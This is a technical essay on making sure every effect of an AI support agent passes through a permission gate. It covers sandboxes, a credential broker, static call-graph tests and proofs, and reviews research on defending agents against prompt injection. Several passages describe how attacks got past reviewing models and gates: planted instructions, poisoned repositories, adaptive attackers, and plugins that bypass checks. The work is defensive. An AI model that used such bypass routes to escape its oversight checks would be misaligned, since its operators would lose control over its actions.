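A rule that forbids an effect always takes priority. Otherwise, Kairos releases the effect without consulting the model if the values that control it, such as a recipient or web address, came from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. The model decides the remaining cases but can't overturn a refusal. In the tests without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects by itself.

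### How well the two research systems worked

Joos and Pradel built 340 attacks by combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them: an instruction planted in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script on the computer and a poisoned code repository. Each attack accompanied a real programming task. Hempel and colleagues used AgentDojo, with 629 attacks, and two related sets of tests. AgentDyn has tasks whose steps the agent can't plan in advance, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its messages to get past the defence.

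| System and test | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Benign tasks completed without it | Benign tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer, programming tasks | 99.4% | 10.6% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Kairos, AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Kairos, AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

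The attacks and agents differ between rows, so comparing the rows doesn't show which system is better. For AgentDyn and AutoDojo, the figures without Kairos come from the benchmarks' own publications.

In Joos and Pradel's tests, AgentBouncer, which refuses harmful calls before they take effect, was clearly better at preventing harm than AgentSentinel, which watches events and kills a process after a harmful one. Under AgentSentinel, 33.8% of attacks succeeded, including 24 in which the full damage had occurred by the time the process died. Refusing a single call also disrupts less work than killing a process. AgentBouncer wrongly refused something in 3.4% of benign tool calls, but only 0.25% of benign tool calls failed as a result, because many programs can continue after a permission error.

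Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer did something that wasn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Others wrote malicious code to a file that a shell runs when it starts. The model's input identified the file that the call would change but didn't include the new contents. Joos and Pradel tested one agent. They prepared their attacks beforehand, so the results don't show how well AgentBouncer would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

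The Kairos results are weaker evidence about the boundary because the tools in these benchmarks exist only in memory, with no real files or network requests to intercept. Hempel and colleagues instead converted each tool call into an event for the monitor. These events named the tool and its arguments, information that isn't available at the real boundary. The tests therefore measured the policy, the holding mechanism and the reviewing model without the semantic gap they would face in practice. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once. In separate measurements, the virtual machine added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each web request. The reviewing model increased the number of tokens (pieces of text that models process) by 17.7% in runs without attacks and 33.6% in runs with them.

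Holding effects has a drawback that the benign tasks don't show. On AgentDyn, agents under attack completed 55.5% of the user's tasks without Kairos but only 37.1% with it, because later steps often depended on something that Kairos was holding. If the shop's agent had a refund held, it would receive a stand-in reply and might tell the customer that her money was on its way. To prevent this, the shop would have to decide on any held refund before the agent answered her.

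Both groups also tested a strict version of their system, which used no language model and refused everything the fixed rules didn't permit. With the strict version of AgentBouncer, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks. On AgentDojo, the strict version of Kairos stopped about as many attacks as the full version and completed 42.7% of benign tasks.

The 8.2% figure is a poor guide to how much ordinary sandboxes hinder an agent, because AgentBouncer's general rules didn't allow the agent to write to the project it was supposed to repair. Codex allows this by default. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for work with a known pattern. The support agent does the same few things repeatedly, so the shop has little reason to add a reviewing model that an attacker might manipulate. Some of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded because the user had told the agent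 to follow a document and the reviewing model treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

### Keeping the payment key outside the process

A sandbox restricts where code can connect, and a credential determines what the code can do once connected. At present the payment key is in the agent's memory, where the nightly job and every plugin can use it. The shop can move the key to a credential broker, a separate program that holds keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. If the broker also contains the gate and nothing else has the key, a request that bypasses the gate may still reach the payment company, but the company will reject it as unauthenticated.

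Several sandboxes for coding agents already include a simple broker. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a proxy that adds the real key to requests for particular hosts, so the key never enters the sandbox. In Strands Box, the agent has a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real key in outgoing requests. An agent tricked into printing its settings can reveal only the placeholder, which doesn't work from another computer.

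But a broker of this kind adds the key to any request for the right host, so a plugin can send an authenticated refund request without knowing the payment key. The broker is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Hiding the key prevents its theft, but the broker must also check what each request would do to prevent misuse.

The shop's broker should therefore accept refund requests rather than web requests, and apply the rules itself:

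```python
# broker.py runs outside the sandbox and alone has the key
def refund(order_id, amount, session_token):
    customer_id = logins.customer_for(session_token)
    with refund_lock:
        order_id, amount = authorize_refund(
            order_id, amount, customer_id)
        ORDERS[order_id].refunded += amount
    payments.refund(order_id, amount, key=PAYMENT_KEY)
```

`ORDERS` has to be the broker's own copy of the records, because a plugin could change the copy in the agent's memory. The broker can't rely on the agent's process for the customer's identity either. The shop's login system issues a session token when the customer signs in, the agent passes the token to the broker, and the broker looks up which customer it belongs to. A plugin could still misuse the token of a customer who is in a conversation, but only to refund her own orders within the limits.

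The broker also needs careful testing. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in small virtual machines and keep their keys in a proxy on the host. A change to a third-party add-on could cause the proxy to release keys to destinations the developer had never approved, without a new request for approval. The virtual machine's isolation did not prevent this because the flaw was in the proxy, outside the machine. The flaw affected the integrations for 13 services, and Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026. PCQuest found no confirmation of widespread exploitation. The flaw resembles the problem Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembering an earlier check, because the developer had approved one version of the add-on and the proxy applied that approval to a different one.

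### Both measures in the support agent

The sandbox and the broker deal with different parts of the remaining problem:

| Effect site | What the sandbox and proxy prevent | What the broker prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. metrics request | contact with hosts that aren't on the list | nothing | the library sends the metrics service too much data |
| 4. `make_pdf` | writes outside the receipts folder, and contact with unlisted hosts | use of the payment key | it overwrites another customer's receipt |
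| 5. nightly retry | nothing, while the payment company is on the list | refunds that break the shop's rules | it pays a permitted refund twice if the first result was unclear |
| 6. plugins | changes to the agent's files, and contact with unlisted hosts | refunds that break the shop's rules | a plugin sends customer data to a permitted host |

At site 4, the new process still starts before the gate has checked the email, but it can now do much less damage. If it downloads the shop's logo, the request will fail until somebody adds the logo's host to the proxy's list. The shop could instead store the logo locally and start `make_pdf` in a narrower sandbox with no network access, because a restricted process can always restrict its children further.

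The nightly job will stop working when the key moves, because it calls the payment library directly. That failure is useful because it exposes a route that the code search missed. The shop should move the queue and the job into the broker so the broker's rules cover retries too. Nothing in the agent's process then needs to contact the payment company, so the shop can remove the company from the proxy's allowlist. A plugin that tries to pay a refund directly will have neither a connection nor a key.

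Plugins remain the hardest case because they share the agent's memory. A plugin can still replace the gate's check on email addresses and use the mail account to write to a stranger. The shop can prevent this by moving the mail account's password to the broker too, along with the rule that email goes only to the customer's own address. But a plugin can also read every order the agent loads and send the details in a request to the metrics service. The proxy will permit that request because it permits the host. To prevent it, the shop would have to run the plugins in a separate process without the order data, or stop loading them.

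## Showing that no route avoids the gate

Now that the broker holds the payment key, the shop may want to assure an auditor that the support agent can't produce any effect without the gate's permission. That sentence is too loose to check against code. A checkable version covers every entry point that the model can influence, every effect in the inventory and every execution of the program. It makes three demands:

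- The program passes the gate before it produces the effect.
- The program obeys the gate's decision.
- The effect uses the same values that the gate checked.

The original nightly job never goes through the gate. A function that logs a refusal and pays anyway doesn't enforce the gate's decision, and one that adds a delivery charge after the check pays an amount the gate never approved. The claim doesn't cover whether the gate's rules are good, so a gate with a million-dollar limit could meet all three requirements.

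### Two tests on the code

The gate-removal test applies when a gate function contains the effect, as `refund` does in the shop's broker. The developer deletes that function from the call graph and repeats the search from the entry points:

```python
def search_without(removed, entry_points, calls):
    reached = set(entry_points) - removed
    to_visit = deque(reached)
    while to_visit:
        for g in calls[to_visit.popleft()]:
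            if g not in reached and g not in removed:
                reached.add(g)
                to_visit.append(g)
    return reached
```

If a search still reaches a function that makes a payment after the gate is deleted from the graph, some path to that payment avoids the gate. The earlier search kept only one path to each site, so it couldn't show that every path passes through the gate. Searching with the gate deleted shows whether any path in the graph avoids it, and takes no longer than an ordinary search.

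In the original support agent, by contrast, `issue_refund` calls the payment library itself after `gate.check` returns. Deleting `gate.check` leaves that call in place, so the gate-removal test would wrongly report site 1.

For code like this, the developer needs the dominance test, which looks at the order of statements inside a function. It uses a control-flow graph, whose nodes are statements and whose edges show which statement can run next. A check dominates an effect if every path from the start of the function to the effect goes through the check. In this version of `issue_refund`, it doesn't:

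```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    if amount > 20:
        gate.check("refund", order_id, amount)
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

A 15-dollar refund skips the check. An analyser can find this by deleting the check from the control-flow graph and looking for a remaining path to the refund.

Even if a check dominates the payment, the program may ignore the answer:

```python
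try:
    gate.check("refund", order_id, amount)
except Refused:
    log.warning("refund refused")
payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The test therefore has to require that the gate gives permission. Because `gate.check` raises an error when it refuses, its normal return has to dominate the payment. Here a path through the `except` block also leads to the payment, so the code fails the test. *Agenra* identifies the same mistake as a breach of mediation, in which the connecting code logs a refusal and runs the tool anyway.

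The analyser also has to confirm that the check covers the right kind of effect, and that nothing changes the order or the amount between the check and the payment. If the check and the payment are in different functions, every caller of the payment function needs its own check. If there are ten callers, an eleventh added without a check creates a route that avoids the gate. When the gate function contains the payment, new callers go through the check automatically.

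### The support agent before and after repairs

The dominance test can run on the original program with five entry points: the three tools, the nightly timer and start-up.

| Effect site | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. payment | passes | the gate checks the order and amount before the payment |
| 2. email | passes for the recipient | the gate never receives the body |
| 3. metrics request | fails | there is no check |
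| 4. new process | fails | the process starts before the check |
| 5. retried payment | fails | the timer reaches it without a check |
| 6. plugin import | fails | unknown code runs without a check |

The shop can repair the program by moving its effectful calls into the broker, so that the agent's own code has none:

| Effect site | Repair |
|---|---|
| 3. metrics request | the broker reports that a lookup happened, without the order number, to a fixed address |
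| 4. new process | the broker checks that the order belongs to the customer, then starts `make_pdf` in a sandbox without network access |
| 5. retried payment | the nightly job runs in the broker, and checks the owner and the current ceiling before each payment |
| 6. plugin import | ordinary import statements replace the list in the configuration file |

Sites 1 and 2 also move, and the shop can then run the gate-removal test on the agent, with the broker's functions removed. The repair to site 6 lets the search follow the plugins' code for the first time, so this run may find a path that avoids the gate. Suppose one plugin awards loyalty points by sending each purchase to a marketing company. The search would report a path from start-up to a web request, and the shop would have to move that request into the broker or drop the plugin.

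After that, the search finds no unmediated route from the agent. The dominance test still has to pass inside the broker, but the broker has only a few functions. The clean result depends on several assumptions:

- the catalogue includes every library call that can produce an effect;
- the list of entry points is complete;
- the call graph has no missing edges;
- no code replaces a function while the program runs;
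- `make_pdf` and the compiled libraries have only the effects in the inventory;
- the shop runs the same code that it analysed.

Some of these assumptions are doubtful for a Python program. For refunds, the sandbox and the broker remove much of this doubt, because the assumptions about edges and replaced functions then have to hold only inside the broker, which loads no plugins.

The evidence is weaker for customer data, because the agent still needs a connection to the model provider and the inventory left that traffic out. A plugin could send order details to the provider and the result would still be clean.

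### Type labels in the Linux kernel

Kernel developers faced a larger version of this problem two decades ago. Linux Security Modules, a framework for adding access rules to the kernel, places hooks, which are calls to an authorization function, at many points inside the kernel. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) explain that checks inside the kernel have security and performance advantages over checks at the system-call boundary. But it is harder to verify that the hooks cover every sensitive operation.

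Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, treated this as a type-checking problem. CQUAL attaches labels, called qualifiers, to the types in C code. A protected object, such as the kernel's record of a file, starts out labelled unchecked. Passing a hook changes the label to checked, and functions that perform sensitive operations accept only checked objects. CQUAL follows the labels through the code and reports a type error wherever an unchecked object could reach one of those functions.

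With extra analyses based on the GCC compiler, the method could verify complete mediation of operations on key kernel data structures. It also revealed potential vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed that one was exploitable. However, CQUAL reported over 500 type errors along paths through the kernel, and most were false alarms. Zhang and colleagues considered that too many to examine by hand, and named false alarms as their main problem.

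CQUAL could also miss an error. If the code read an object from an unlabeled field, CQUAL would infer whatever label the next step required and report no error.

The code can also call the wrong hook. In the support agent, a call to `gate.check("email", to)` just before a refund would satisfy a test that accepted any check. Zhang and colleagues showed that CQUAL could also look for the right check if somebody supplied a list of the authorization each operation requires.

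Edwards and colleagues tested the same hooks on a running kernel and found some placement errors. Their tools complement the type analysis the way an audit hook complements a code search.

### Code that is easier to check

The shop can borrow the kernel researchers' labels by giving approved refunds a type of their own:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class ApprovedRefund:          # only the gate creates these
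    order_id: str
    amount: Decimal

def pay(refund: ApprovedRefund):
    payments.refund(refund.order_id, refund.amount)
```

A type checker will report any call that passes `pay` an ordinary order number. The approval also contains the approved values, so the payment uses the ones that the gate checked. Python doesn't enforce types when the program runs, and nothing stops other code from creating an `ApprovedRefund`. The developer therefore has to search for places outside the gate that create one, but that search is much smaller than searching for every route to a payment.

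Some languages let a developer hide a function from other parts of a program. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system written in Rust whose kernel contains a gate for tool calls. The function that makes a tool call without a check is visible only inside its own crate, Rust's unit of compilation, so a reviewer can rule out other callers by reading only that crate. Python has only a naming convention, a leading underscore, which other code can ignore.

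Object-capability languages go further by letting code use only the objects that it created or was passed. A plugin can't import the payment library, so it can pay a refund only if it receives a reference to an object that pays refunds. A reviewer can therefore work out what can reach a payment by tracing which code holds that reference. Python lets any module import any other, but a developer can get a similar effect by running untrusted code in a more restrictive format. The agents in Son's system run as WebAssembly, a portable code format, and can call only the 18 functions that the kernel provides.

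With effect types, a function's type shows which effects it can have. In Haskell, a function that can write a file or send a request normally has `IO` in its type. A reviewer can skip any function without `IO`, except that the language has a few ways to bypass this rule, which need a separate search. Koka, a research language, distinguishes kinds of effect, including network and file access.

Developers can get some of the same information about existing code from a capability report, which Capslock, a free program from Google, produces for Go packages. Capslock follows calls from a package through its dependencies to privileged functions in the standard library, and lists the capabilities it finds, such as network access or starting programs. It can also compare two versions of a package, so a developer would notice if a date-formatting library gained network access in an update. It separately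 flags features that limit its analysis, such as calls into C code and reflection. The report shows what a dependency could do, but not whether a gate controls it.

### Checking that every effect has a sandbox

Code analysis alone often can't determine whether an effect is acceptable, because the arguments aren't known until the tool is called. It can show that a tool writes files, but not whether a particular call will write to the user's project or to her shell's start-up file. A sandbox can check the actual path, but only if the tool's developer remembered to use one. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, combine the two methods so that each makes up for the other's weakness.

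The tool's developer replaces each effectful library call with a version that also takes a sandbox configuration and fails if the call would break it. A static analysis then lists the tool's effects, treating sandboxed and plain writes as different effects, and confirms that no code in the tool could have modified the configuration before it reached the sandbox. The server sends the resulting summary to the user's client. Before each call, the client compares the summary with its policy. It refuses the call if the summary includes a plain effect that the policy doesn't explicitly allow. Otherwise, it sends a configuration for that call.

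The prototype handles tool servers written in Rust. Adam and colleagues tried it on three situations, each with an ordinary version and a harmful one. In the first, a developer asks the agent to save a key in a settings file and edit her shell's start-up file, and in the harmful version the model picks the wrong directory. In the second, she works on an open-source library and a private application through the same server, and in the harmful version that server also reports tool use to an outside metrics service without disclosing it. The third is the publication of a project on GitHub, with or without a private key in it. In this table, "correct" means that the set-up allowed the ordinary version and blocked the harmful one:

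| Set-up | Settings file | Metrics | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | allowed both | allowed both | allowed both |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | blocked both | allowed both | allowed both |
| Code analysis alone | blocked both | correct | correct |
| Analysis and configurable sandboxes | correct | correct | correct |

The fixed sandbox never permits changes to start-up files, so it blocked an edit that the developer had requested. Code analysis alone couldn't determine which file a write would change, so it refused every write.

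This is a small test of an early prototype. It replayed recorded sessions on one server, and Adam and colleagues added the undisclosed metrics request themselves. They also assumed that a correct policy existed for every request. To use the method with remote tools, a client would need proof that the server is running the analysed code. Special hardware can supply that proof.

The support agent is harder to analyse because it is written in Python. Rust's strict types help the analyser classify effects reliably. Adam and colleagues expect a sound analysis of Python or JavaScript to be much harder, and to reject more harmless tool calls. Their analysis also stops where a tool calls a shell command, a database or a web service.

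### A count of paths and its correction

Son's gate has a more ambitious aim, which is to cover every route from an agent to the rest of the operating system. The first version of the paper claimed that the gate mediated all of 123 paths. In the July 2026 revision, Son withdrew that claim and published the results of a rebuilt test, which lists 59 paths:

| Route from the agent | Paths | Through the gate | No verdict needed | Not yet covered |
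|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to WebAssembly code | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The paths that need no verdict either read only descriptive information or touch no protected resource. The other 49 paths should all pass the gate, and 43 do. The remaining six are system calls for storing and fetching data and for exchanging messages, and Son plans to cover them at a later milestone.

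The revised result is more useful than the original claim of 100% because it identifies the six calls that lack a check, so users can keep agents away from them. The 100% figure didn't show which paths the author had counted. The paper also lists limits to its argument, which relies on a correct WebAssembly compiler, for example, and excludes the case where a file path comes to refer to something else after the gate has checked it. Son works alone, and nobody else appears to have repeated the count.

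Complete mediation ensures that every call reaches the gate, but the gate can still permit a dangerous one. Son's gate relies mainly on a language model to recognise dangerous calls, and fixed rules can also refuse a call before or after the model classifies it. On 101 labelled tool calls, the model and rules together permitted 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones.

### What a proof leaves to trust

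Lean is a programming language in which a developer can also write mathematical proofs about a program and have a computer check them. *Agenra* uses Lean for the part of the gate that decides whether a call is allowed. One theorem is that each action needing a reviewer's approval has used up an approval for exactly that operation and those arguments, and that no approval is used twice. Unlike a set of tests, the theorem covers every possible request.

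The theorem has premises, however, and complete mediation is one of them. For a refund, the work would divide like this:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the rules permit this request, given earlier ones | partly proved in Lean |
| Translate the shop's policy into the form that the Lean code uses | trusted Python code |
| Run exactly the operation and arguments that the Lean code checked | trusted Python code |
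| Declare every effect that each tool has | trusted to the shop |
| Send every refund through the gate | assumed |

The proof would therefore do nothing about site 5. It also wouldn't protect the gate from the plugins, because *Agenra* relies on Python objects to keep the agent away from its controls and acknowledges that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code.

In one of the paper's own experiments, a tool that works on several records at once had declared fewer effects than it performed, so the gate admitted an undeclared deletion. This did not contradict any theorem. In another experiment, the policy for sending a report lacked a rule about where the text had to come from. When the researchers replayed calls that agents had proposed, the gate enforced the installed policy correctly but admitted five calls that the missing rule would have refused.

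Proofs are still valuable for questions that people answer badly by intuition. Suppose a task may delete record B once and record A once, and the gate counts each deletion against the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens B's permission to cover A as well. Deleting A and then B now fails, because deleting A uses up the widened permission and leaves none for B. Deleting A twice, which the old policy refused, now succeeds. *Agenra* can certify that a policy change keeps every permitted sequence of calls working. In a set of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that did so and none of the other 30. A certificate doesn't show that the new policy is safe, because the change may also permit a harmful sequence.

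Where no certificate applies, *Agenra* can search every sequence of calls up to a chosen length. For one small reporting task, searching sequences of up to six events took less than a second, and up to eight took about two and a half minutes. If the search finds no route around the gate, that result holds only up to the chosen length, and only if the model of the tools includes everything they might return.

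### Adding a route on purpose

A test that has never failed may be unable to detect a route that avoids the gate. Developers can check this by adding such a route and seeing whether the test reports it. Zheng and Yang (2026) use this approach on a chain of security controls in *CONTINUITY*. Both are founders of ZAST.AI, which publishes the system.

Zheng and Yang's chain resembles a payment that passes through several programs. One program approves the request, another translates it for the payment service, and the last carries it out, but only with a single-use permit for that exact action. Zheng and Yang created 32 types of fault, such as a changed amount or an expired approval, and tried 20 variations of each in each of four settings, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None of the attacks caused a harmful effect in the full system, which also completed all 700 ordinary tasks.

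One type of fault calls the effect directly and skips the final program. When Zheng and Yang switched off the requirement that every effect go through that program, the direct call succeeded even though every signature and permit on the normal route still worked. This change reopened 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting in the test. They also prove that a single reachable bypass defeats the guarantee for that kind of effect, however good the checks on the normal route are.

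A weaker version of the system shows why the approved values must stay the same until the effect happens. It approved each request at the start and required a permit at the end, but didn't check the translation between them. A faulty translator could replace a merchant's name with an attacker's account number, and the permit would then match the altered payment. 65.6% of the attacks succeeded against this version.

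Zheng and Yang caution that these figures don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. They designed both the faults and the checks, no language model took part, and every effect was simulated in memory. The results do show that the checks work on the faults they were written for, and that removing a check usually makes the outcome visibly worse.

The shop can write similar tests for its code search and its sandbox:

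```python
def test_search_finds_added_routes():
    for name in ["alias", "dictionary", "callback"]:
        extra = f"tests/added_routes/{name}.py"
        assert unmediated_routes(AGENT_FILES + [extra]), name

def test_agent_cannot_contact_payment_company():
    with pytest.raises(OSError):        # runs inside the sandbox
        socket.create_connection((PAYMENT_HOST, 443), timeout=3)
```

Each file in `added_routes` contains a refund that avoids the broker in a different way. If the search misses the one that uses a callback, the shop learns that its clean result doesn't cover callbacks. As with `require_sandbox`, the shop should also run the sandbox test once outside the sandbox and confirm that it fails.

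The shop can also check real payments by comparing the payment company's list of refunds with the broker's log of approvals every night. Each refund should match one approval for the same order and amount. A refund with no matching approval reveals a bypass, even one that uses a copy of the key on a computer nobody thought to search, but only after the money has gone.

### What each kind of evidence supports

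These methods justify claims of different strength:

| Evidence | What the shop can claim |
|---|---|
| Somebody has reviewed a list of effect sites | every route we know of has a check |
| The gate-removal and dominance tests find nothing | our analyser finds no unmediated route from these entry points to these library calls |
| The analyser also finds added routes, and actual effects match the gate's approvals | the analyser can find these kinds of route, and no recorded effect in this period lacked an approval |
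| The agent's process has neither the credential nor the connection it needs | code in that process can't produce the effect by itself, if the kernel, proxy and broker work and nobody else has the key |
| A sound analysis covers all the code | this code contains no unmediated route, if the analyser is correct and its assumptions hold |
| A computer has checked a proof | the proved property holds for every input that the proof covers, if its premises are true |

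A proof lower in the table doesn't replace the evidence above it. *Agenra* has a machine-checked proof about its decisions, but an application that uses it may have only a reviewed list to show that every effect reaches the gate. The shop should separately grade the evidence that each effect passes through the gate, follows its decision and uses the values it checked. The weakest of these three grades limits what the shop can claim about the effect as a whole.

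The shop has fairly strong evidence that the repaired support agent can't pay a refund without the broker's approval. The agent's process has no key and no route to the payment company, the dominance test covers the few functions in the broker that can pay, and the nightly comparison would expose a mistake in either. The shop can make this claim to its auditor, with the list of assumptions attached. It can't make a similar claim about customer data, because its only evidence that no plugin misuses the connection to the model provider is a search of Python code, which may have missed a path.
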